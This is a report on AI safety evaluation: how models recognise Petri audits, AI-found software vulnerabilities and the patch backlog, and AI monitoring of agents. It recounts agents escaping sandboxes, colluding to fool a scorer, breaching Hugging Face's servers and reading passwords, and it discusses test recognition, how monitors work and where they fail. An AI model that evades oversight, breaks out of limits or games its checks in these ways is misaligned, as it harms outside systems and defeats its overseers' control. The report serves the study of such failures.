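A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite research in which some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of Petri audits. In other research, models comparing a Petri audit with a real conversation rated the audit less realistic 95% of the time.

The first figure is a minimum for how often models suspect they are being tested, because a model can suspect this without writing it down. The second is closer to a maximum, because a model that can identify a test when asked might not have noticed it otherwise.

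Petri 2.0 added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and Anthropic's staff rewrote many of the seed instructions. Together, these changes cut Claude models' voiced suspicion of being tested by a median of 47%. But several of the tested models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, staff concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become so subtle that some models missed them.

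Ahlqvist and colleagues spend more computing power on each message. The auditor drafts four versions, a copy of the target criticises them twice for realism, and another copy picks the one that looks most like real use. To measure the effect, they ask the target to compare each audit with a real conversation. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit as more realistic 50% of the time:

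| Target | Audit picked as more realistic, before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The gains are substantial, but most audits are still easy to recognise. The gains may also partly reflect the target model's own preferences, because copies of it helped write the messages and then judged the results. However, the target also voiced suspicion less often, as measured by separate judges.

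Petri has an add-on for coding agents called Dish, which runs the target inside its real software. According to Meridian Labs, the target receives the same standing instructions and tool definitions as in normal use. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' tests, adding Dish alone raised the rate from 9% to 21% on Sonnet 4.6, but the rate reached no more than 3% on four other models.

More realistic tests also changed what the auditors found, showing that unrealistic tests can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests that were obvious, but it went along with some that appeared gradually within routine work. GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour improved, largely because the old scenarios had provoked dramatic acts, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic ones didn't.

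For about the same cost as making audits more realistic, Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several attempts. The worst attempt revealed more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits did. They think adding turns is the better way to provoke as much misbehaviour as possible, because current models rarely seem to game tests. Realism will matter more if models start doing so more often.

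The effect on the 3 ÷ n bound depends on which tests a model recognises. If it recognised a random 20% of a million tests and always behaved well in those, the other 800,000 would still limit failures to 3,750 in a billion uses. But recognition probably isn't random. Models are more likely to notice extreme scenarios, which tests for the worst behaviour often use, so those tests may be the least informative.

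### What people still contribute

After testing more than 100 products, Microsoft's red team recommended automation to cover more risks, but argued that people remained essential for several kinds of judgement (*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, January 2025). Experts can tell whether an answer about medicine or weapons is dangerous, people who know a language and culture can recognise harms that an English-language test would miss, and a person has to judge how a reply would affect a user in distress.

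Later work mostly supports this, though in narrower ways. People still supply Petri's original ideas, and it took people to discover that some models had simply missed the opportunity to misbehave. Ahlqvist and colleagues discarded 32 of Petri's 181 seed instructions as unsuitable before their main experiments. VERA is the best evidence on the other side, since models wrote its cases without a person designing each one. But it depends on risks that researchers had already described, and nobody has shown that its checks match expert judgement.

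Besides the transcripts that the judge rated worst, people should read a random sample of those in which it found little wrong, to look for failures it missed. By the same formula, if a sample of 300 contains no failures, the judge has probably missed failures in no more than 1% of this group. Reading 300 transcripts at an hour each would take one person 50 working days, and the first Petri trial could still contain up to about 78 missed failures.

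## Whether finding more software vulnerabilities makes anyone safer

AI models now find flaws in widely used software much faster than people repair them. Finding a flaw makes users safer only after someone writes a fix and users install it. Companies have quickly repaired many flaws in code they own, but repair is much slower in open-source software. By November 2026, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, though many of the others may not need an urgent fix.

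### How a model scans code

The scanning tools that Anthropic offers to security teams, described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), divide the work among several copies of Claude. A scan goes roughly like this:

1. The model maps the program. It works out which parts handle data from strangers, such as network messages or uploaded files, and decides where to look first.
2. It forms a suspicion. According to Anthropic, Claude may look for mistakes like ones that developers have already fixed elsewhere, recognise a pattern that often causes trouble, or work out which input would break a piece of logic.
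3. It tests the suspicion by running the program with that input and checking whether it crashes or does something it shouldn't.
4. It drops the suspicions that failed and writes a report on the rest, with instructions for reproducing each problem and sometimes a proposed fix.

One flaw on Anthropic's public list was in NSS, a security library that Firefox uses. The code reserved memory for 22 optional connection extensions, but there were 23. A model could notice the mismatch by reading the code, then confirm it by setting up a connection with all 23 and checking whether the program wrote past the end of that memory. Attackers can sometimes use such a mistake to take control of a program.

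Older tools called fuzzers feed a program altered inputs until something breaks, mostly without reading its code. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, that more than five million automated tests had missed.

### The ten thousand vulnerabilities

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities, and scanned open-source projects itself. According to a common account, which also appears in PwC's report, Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it had found ten thousand serious vulnerabilities.

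That account gets the order of events wrong. At the launch, Anthropic claimed "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities. The figure of more than ten thousand came on 22 May and included vulnerabilities that about 50 partners had found in the project's first month. Anthropic said it withheld the model because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

Anthropic widened access in October, when it opened Mythos 5.1, a later model in the same family, to security teams that pass its vetting, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The version with the fewest restrictions is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls.

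CNA reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scanning found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of them were rated high or critical. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. But these figures all count discoveries, and most of the public evidence on repairs comes from the much smaller open-source part of the project.

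### From discovery to patch

By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be real flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

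Anthropic (2026) also publishes a running count for flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May figures for reports and patches to a security mailing list, which allows a comparison:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
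| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |

Human checking delays reports of many of these flaws to maintainers. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the reviewed flaws to maintainers, which it attributes to limited capacity. It sent another 3,225 to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

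The low number of patches drew early criticism. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He also objected that outsiders had to trust Anthropic because it wouldn't release the details.

Anthropic had offered three explanations: most reports were still within the 90 days it allows before publishing a flaw, it was probably missing some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. The first explanation is now weaker, because all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had passed the 90-day mark by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The true share is probably lower, unless Anthropic is missing many patches.

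Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The best evidence against him is from Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, later found and fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview. The comparison isn't controlled, because the later search may have had more time, more computing power or better tools.

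### Two counts of the fixes

The security company VulnCheck has followed the project through Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,736 ledger entries in September, out of 26,153 findings, and 202 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 7,349 entries by November but only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, which looks as if repairs had nearly stopped.

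Anthropic's dashboard, however, shows the number of patches rising from 421 to 629 over the same period. Garrity had noticed in September that the dashboard and ledger totals didn't match, and he suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger partly with AI and reviewed it too little. Until Anthropic reconciles the totals, the ledger is weak evidence that repairs have stalled. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

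Neither count measures how many people are safer. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a flaw as patched once a patch has landed after the report went out, whether or not users have installed it. Installing the patch can be a separate problem. Stenberg (2026), in *There's a libcurl.dll in my system32*, describes a large American power company that found an outdated copy of his software on a Windows computer and asked him for an update. He couldn't provide one because another application had installed that copy, and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

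### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

Anthropic's rate of valid findings rose from 90.6% in May to 94.2% in November, although the May figure covers only flaws that the model had rated high or critical. A finding counts as valid if the bug is real, even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, perhaps because an attacker could never reach the code.

Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program that much of the internet relies on. When someone ran Mythos Preview on its code in the spring, the model reported five vulnerabilities. The maintainers found that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

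A larger test followed in November, when curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner. This free service scans open-source projects and sends the results to their maintainers without human review. The first email listed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---:|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
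| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a patch that would have created the flaw | 1 |

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 (91%) described real problems, which is close to Anthropic's own rate, and 11% described vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in 2026. The maintainers have raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which may explain some of the difference.

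Anthropic's own test gave a better result. Professional testers examined 97 findings from an early version of the scanner and judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). All 97 had high or critical severity ratings, and they came from 48 projects. The 45 curl findings came from a single, heavily examined program, and the scanner had rated 44 of them low. The testers also weren't the people who would have to fix the flaws.

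Maintainers often consider a flaw less serious than Claude does. Garrity compared their ratings of the same ledger entries and found that Claude had marked 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers had marked 51.3%. Maintainers usually know better than Claude how people use their program, but they may also have reasons to play down its flaws. Either way, a label that applies to nine findings in ten is little help in deciding which to fix first.

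Duplicates also reduce the value of the findings. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 in November, which it put at 4.4% of all findings. But Anthropic marks duplicates only on the ledger, where they make up about 22% of the entries. The ledger had only two in September, so Anthropic probably labelled a large batch at once. Some may be flaws that the model found twice, and others may be flaws that somebody else found first. VulnCheck gives the example of a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it.

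### Too many reports, bad and good

Before the reports from Mythos Preview arrived, maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor ones that other people had written with AI. The curl project closed its public bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities, after unverified AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. FFmpeg's maintainers called such reports "CVE slop". (A CVE is an entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities.)

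The quality of reports then improved, but the workload didn't fall. Anderegg (2026) wrote in *On curl and Mythos* in May that almost all reports to curl were now legitimate, and that they were still arriving at the same pace. OpenSSL's Anton Arapov told Help Net Security that early AI reports were "appalling", while Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

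A good report can take more of a maintainer's time than a bad one, because it has to be followed by a fix. By the summer, curl's maintainers were neglecting other parts of the program to deal with vulnerability reports. In July they accepted none, and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He didn't yet know whether it had given attackers an advantage, but thought it unlikely.

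Projects still have to read the reports, however, because ignoring them all to save time would mean missing the rare one that matters. In October, curl released an update early because one report had revealed a serious flaw, only the third since 2021 to get the project's "high" rating. The same release fixed 21 lesser vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

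The public catalogues are also under strain. The US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and other details to CVE entries, and many companies use these to decide what to patch first. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the database's operators have acknowledged that they can now add details only to the highest-risk entries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Most of that rise came before Mythos Preview. Of the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by early November, VulnCheck could link only 442 to Anthropic.

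AI may still be adding to the total in other ways. Epoch AI, a research group, found a spike in vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations, and thinks easier discovery is almost certainly part of the cause. A proposed US law would give the CVE programme a permanent legal basis and make adding these details part of its formal mission, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The law wouldn't by itself provide people to do the work.

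### Faster repair by owners

Mozilla's 271 fixes are the strongest evidence that AI does more than lengthen the queue of vulnerabilities waiting to be fixed. Mozilla owns Firefox, employs people to maintain it and can release an update when it chooses.

Other companies have also fixed vulnerabilities quickly. Customers used Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and proposes fixes, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. That is about 700 a week, compared with an average of about 23 a week for the vulnerabilities Anthropic found in open-source software. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The companies' vulnerabilities may also have been easier to fix.

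Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). "Security issues" could include minor problems such as outdated settings, so the number isn't comparable with the 629 patches in open-source software.

AI can also help maintainers with repairs, though less than the company figures suggest. Anthropic includes any possible patch its tools produce with the report, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Stenberg found a few of the scanner's patches almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs in curl's 45 reports were still unfixed when he wrote about them.

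Most of the support Anthropic has offered pays for AI rather than for maintainers' time. At the launch it committed $100 million in credits for its models and $4 million to open-source foundations. In August it announced another $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to TNW (2026). Those credits can go to patching, to automating scans and repairs, and to designs that prevent whole classes of attack. A scanning service announced at the same time requires a person to approve every patch.

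Designs that prevent whole classes of flaws would save the most human time. Many entries on Anthropic's list are memory errors, which languages such as Rust largely prevent, but Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities curl had confirmed in 2026.

### A model of the backlog

The number of flaws waiting for a fix changes each week by a simple amount:

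change in backlog = findings × share that need a fix − fixes

Garrity's September totals make it possible to estimate the weekly rates for Anthropic's open-source findings:

| Period in 2026 | Findings per week | Fixes per week |
|---|---:|---:|
| 22 May to 8 September | 200 | 21 |
| 8 September to 2 November | 1,500 | 26 |
| Whole period | 640 | 23 |

Discovery sped up about sevenfold and repair by about a quarter. Part of the jump in discovery may be because Anthropic's dashboard now includes findings from other Claude models. Anthropic had counted just over 29,000 findings on 8 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), so nearly 9,000 of the findings in the current total appeared in the last 25 days.

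How much the backlog grew depends heavily on what share of the findings need a fix. If 90% do, it grew by about 550 a week over the whole period. If only 11% do, the share of curl's reports that were vulnerabilities, it grew by about 47 a week. At 23 fixes a week, the backlog grows if more than 3.6% of the findings need a fix.

Maintainers can fix only the flaws they have been told about, so the backlog of reported flaws is more relevant to them. Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week, and the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these were duplicates or bugs that nobody intends to fix. If 22% were duplicates and the rest all needed a fix, maintainers would have needed to fix about 116 a week to keep up, five times as many as they did.

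The quality of the reports affects how many fixes a team can make. Suppose a small team has 40 hours a week for security, and that it takes two hours to check a report and eight to fix a real vulnerability. If there are always more reports waiting, the team's fixes per week are:

fixes = 40 × share real ÷ (checking hours + repair hours × share real)

| | One report in ten is real | Nine in ten are real |
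|---|---:|---:|
| Without AI help | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| AI halves checking time | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| AI halves repair time | 1.7 | 6.4 |

AI that helps check reports is most useful when most of them are bad, but once most are good, AI that helps with repairs is much more useful. Maintainers who now receive mostly legitimate reports therefore need better patches more than better filters. The table understates the work that bad reports create, because it assumes that reports that aren't vulnerabilities need no repair, while most such reports to curl did.

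### When risk falls

A growing backlog doesn't necessarily mean growing risk. Some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found are decades old, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had been there for 27 years. Moving such a flaw from the unknown ones to a private list doesn't make it more dangerous, provided the list stays private. Risk depends roughly on two other quantities:

risk = number of unfixed flaws × chance that an attacker exploits each one

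The number of unfixed flaws, including those nobody has found, falls only if developers fix more flaws than they add in new code. The chance of an attack may be rising, because attackers can use AI too. Google has confirmed that attackers used an exploit developed with AI against a previously unknown flaw, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

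Suppose a collection of programs has 10,000 exploitable flaws and developers add 20 more each week. At 23 fixes a week, about 9,840 would remain after a year, a fall of 1.6%. The fixes needed to lower the risk depend on how much more likely attackers become to exploit each flaw:

| Rise in the chance of attack over the year | Fixes needed per week |
|---|---:|
| None | More than 20 |
| 10% | More than 37 |
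| 100% | More than 116 |

The number of findings matters for safety only because developers can't fix a flaw they don't know about. To sustain 116 fixes a week, a scanner has to find at least 116 new, real vulnerabilities a week. Findings beyond that reduce risk only if they are more dangerous than the ones already waiting to be fixed and developers fix them first.

Some flaws are more likely to be exploited than others, so a team that picks the right ones to fix can do much better than these numbers suggest. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442 CVEs linked to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but patches may have prevented some attacks, and others may not be publicly known.

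The Cloud Security Alliance says attackers exploit 28.3% of CVEs within 24 hours of disclosure, but the figure is more likely a share of only the CVEs that attackers exploit. If it applied to all CVEs, attackers would have exploited more than 26,000 of those published in 2026 within a day, which is hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's result. Even the narrower reading would be a good reason to install patches for serious vulnerabilities on the day they appear.

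### Shorter deadlines

Anthropic is giving maintainers less time to fix flaws before disclosure because attackers may find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the 90-day limit to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. The new limits apply to reports made from January 2027 onward, but not to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from the OSS Scanner. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for vulnerabilities, will move to a 60-day limit in February 2027 and a 30-day limit in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026).

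A disclosure deadline puts pressure on maintainers to patch a flaw, but it also makes the flaw public if they miss it. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each week of finding a given flaw themselves. Of 100 unpatched flaws, they would find about 12 in 90 days and about 4 in 30 days. If maintainers would patch all 100 on the last day of a 90-day deadline, a 30-day deadline reduces the number that attackers learn about only if fewer than about 8 are still unpatched when it expires. If the weekly chance is 10%, the 30-day deadline is better even if as many as 59 are still unpatched.

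The case for 30 days therefore depends on how quickly other people find the same flaws. Anthropic argues that other people are now much more likely to find them, and the duplicates on its ledger could help test this claim. Anthropic would need to publish the dates on which its model and the other finder discovered each duplicated flaw, and separate these cases from those in which its own models found the same flaw twice.

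## How AI monitors other AI systems at work

A model that can find flaws in its owner's software can also find them in the computers it runs on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Tests before release don't reveal everything agents will do, so developers also use AI to monitor agents at work. AI can read far more of this activity than people can. But staff and ordinary security tools had detected warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI let the tests continue.

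### What a monitor reads, and when

A transcript gives a monitor three kinds of evidence. *Messages* are what the agent tells the user or other agents. *Actions* are the commands it runs, along with their results. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning the agent writes out before it answers or acts. An agent may report success in a message when the record of its actions shows a failure. If the actions show that the agent deleted a file, the chain of thought may show whether it was tidying up or hiding a mistake.

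The timing determines what an alert can achieve:

| When the monitor reads | What an alert can trigger | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before an action | A block, or a request for the user's approval | It delays the agent and may cover only one step |
| During the task | A pause and a message to a person | Some harm may already have happened |
| Afterwards | An investigation and a search for similar cases | It can't prevent the original harm |

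OpenAI uses AI to check other AI systems before, during and after they act. In its coding product, Codex, a second model can review actions that need extra permissions before they run. Another monitor follows long tasks as they run, and researchers have used AI to search millions of old records for misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why checking single actions isn't enough. The company had told a model to post an experiment's results only to Slack, its internal chat service, but the experiment's public instructions said to post them to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other researchers had already seen the method and used it. In other cases, each step looked acceptable on its own, and the problem was visible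 only in the sequence.

### One task, from first action to decision

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to find out why its nightly stock report has stopped working. The agent may edit the report program and use a test database, but it must not open the live customer database. A monitor reads the instruction and every step the agent takes, and alerts someone when its score for "breaking a limit the user set" rises above 0.80.

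1. **9:00.** The agent opens the program and runs it. The score is 0.02.
2. **9:10.** The test database lacks yesterday's orders. The agent writes in its chain of thought that the live one would have them. The score rises to 0.30.
3. **9:12.** It opens an old settings file, which it is allowed to do, and finds an employee's password. The score is 0.55.
4. **9:13.** It uses the password to connect to the live database. The score jumps to 0.93, so the software pauses the agent and alerts the engineer on duty.
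5. **9:20.** The engineer reads the instruction and the four steps, then the monitor's explanation. She finds no sign that anyone gave permission, so she ends the task, changes the password and checks which customer records the agent opened.
6. **The next day.** Another model searches older transcripts for similar uses of passwords.

The same alert would have been a false alarm if the shop's manager had approved the access by phone. The monitor couldn't have detected this approval from the transcript, but the engineer could have asked the manager.

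If the alert had come half an hour later, the agent could have taken 180 more actions, at one every ten seconds.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic run

OpenAI monitored tens of millions of records of AI agents doing coding work for its staff over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand's summary of an earlier OpenAI disclosure. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to read them all. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the most severe kind. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported themselves. This is a good sign, but it measures recall only for problems that employees noticed.

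These numbers leave out much of the riskiest activity. In its August report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says its monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than on research work, such as the tests where the incident began. It has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. It aims to cover all work in which a model has tools, but doesn't say how much it covers so far.

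OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting a problem. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule works only if false alarms are very rare. Ten million records in five months is about 67,000 a day. If the monitor wrongly paged someone for one in every 1,000 records, staff would get about 67 false alarms a day and, at 30 minutes each, spend about 33 hours checking them. At one in 10,000, they would spend a little over three hours a day.

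The monitor for long tasks in OpenAI's July post can pause a session and ask the user to look at it. OpenAI built it after an internal model kept getting around restrictions, and tested it by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be minor. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model didn't necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour in the replays. One miss was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before running, so it is minor only if severity depends on what happened rather than on what the model tried to do.

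OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access to that model several weeks earlier. It published this on 20 July, the same day its security staff found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach. The statement may be accurate for that model's limited use, but the case shows that a clean record is weak evidence about what happens outside the area a company monitors.

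Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately provided internet access. Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company has also moved 150 product engineers mainly to security work.

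Safeguards also have to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were off for these chats for eleven months, until April 2026. The gap affected people's chats rather than agents, but a company could easily leave some of its agents unmonitored in the same way.

### The Hugging Face incident

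From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a given software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret string. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of OpenAI's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

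METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on 8 July, an agent stuck on such a task began leaving messages in a shared store of software packages. More than 50 others joined within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

Many of the agents were trying to make the automated scorer accept a false success. They quickly worked out how to produce the secret strings, but they assumed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so much of their effort went into defeating a check that OpenAI hadn't built.

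On 10 July, one agent posted Hugging Face passwords it had found on the public internet. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 eventually took part. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If these were spread evenly over two days, about 180 would have happened during a half-hour delay in an alert.

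METR found that agents knew the attack was outside their task and sometimes expressed ethical doubts, but these doubts rarely stopped them. METR also searched the transcripts for agents that had tried to warn a person. It found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. Companies therefore can't count on agents to report one another.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed some early signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own timeline gives the details:

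- **26 May:** At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package store. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July.

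OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was. Better detection alone might not have changed the decision on 27 June, because the responders had already found the message board. OpenAI's new rule could have changed it, since it requires staff to pause unless they can show the alert is false.

The rule could also have limited the damage on 19 July, when agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. A security alert came at 12:03. Under the new rule, which allows 30 minutes to notify staff and 30 minutes to decide, the pause should have come by about 13:03. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for the tool that had raised the alert. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37.

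OpenAI also says that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents had already spent two days discussing ways to cheat by then. But OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident and improving its ability to detect such behaviour. It doesn't say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised that week. Someone would also still have had to act on the page.

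### How METR read 1,300 transcripts

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If an average transcript had three million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute for six hours a day would need about 150 hours to read one and about 32,500 days to read them all.

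They had AI do most of the reading:

1. Software reassembled the messages and files from 1.2 million entries on the message board.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, went through all the transcripts once for each of 12 behaviours, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. It listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
3. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others, then wrote reports that ran to over a thousand pages in total.
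4. The researchers read many of the messages and selected parts of the transcripts, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

The computing cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, and OpenAI provided it free.

To check whether transcripts were missing, METR had an AI agent look for who wrote each of 100 random messages. The agent found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of another six. METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, though with one message untraced, the sample alone allows for up to 4.7% missing. Because parts of many transcripts were lost, METR estimates that they record only a little over 90% of the activity.

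METR first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. In an earlier check of the same kind, tracing suggested that these transcripts held only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated the share at roughly 30% and provided the rest.

METR also had to estimate when each action happened. To test its method, it hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from the times around them. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI then supplied the correct times for 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

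The AI's interpretations were harder to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects other errors remain, and thinks a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of them. It also says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. The counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable approximations, but conclusions about how well the agents cooperated or what motivated them are less certain.

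### From event to discovery

Several incidents have dates for both the event and its discovery:

| Incident | Began | Developer learned of it | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI agents' first message board | 12 May | About 26 May | 2 weeks | An internal team noticed it |
| Agents' administrator access to OpenAI's package store | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days | An outage |
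| Breach of Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | An alert about later activity, then stolen passwords that Hugging Face recognised |
| Earliest of Anthropic's evaluation breaches | April | Late July | About 3 months | A review of old transcripts |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion well before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI publicly identified them as its own five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

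The dates for Anthropic come from a letter by the office of US Representative Casar, which cites the company's own account. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and reported the breaches on 30 July. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for months, and was probably not very hard to find, since the review took only a week. This is a strong case for having AI read such transcripts routinely.

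The table can include only incidents that someone discovered. If some are still unknown, the typical delay is longer than these figures suggest.

### When the monitor shares the agent's weaknesses

METR's investigation also shows why a company shouldn't rely on one model to monitor another. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, but about 5% of the agents were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

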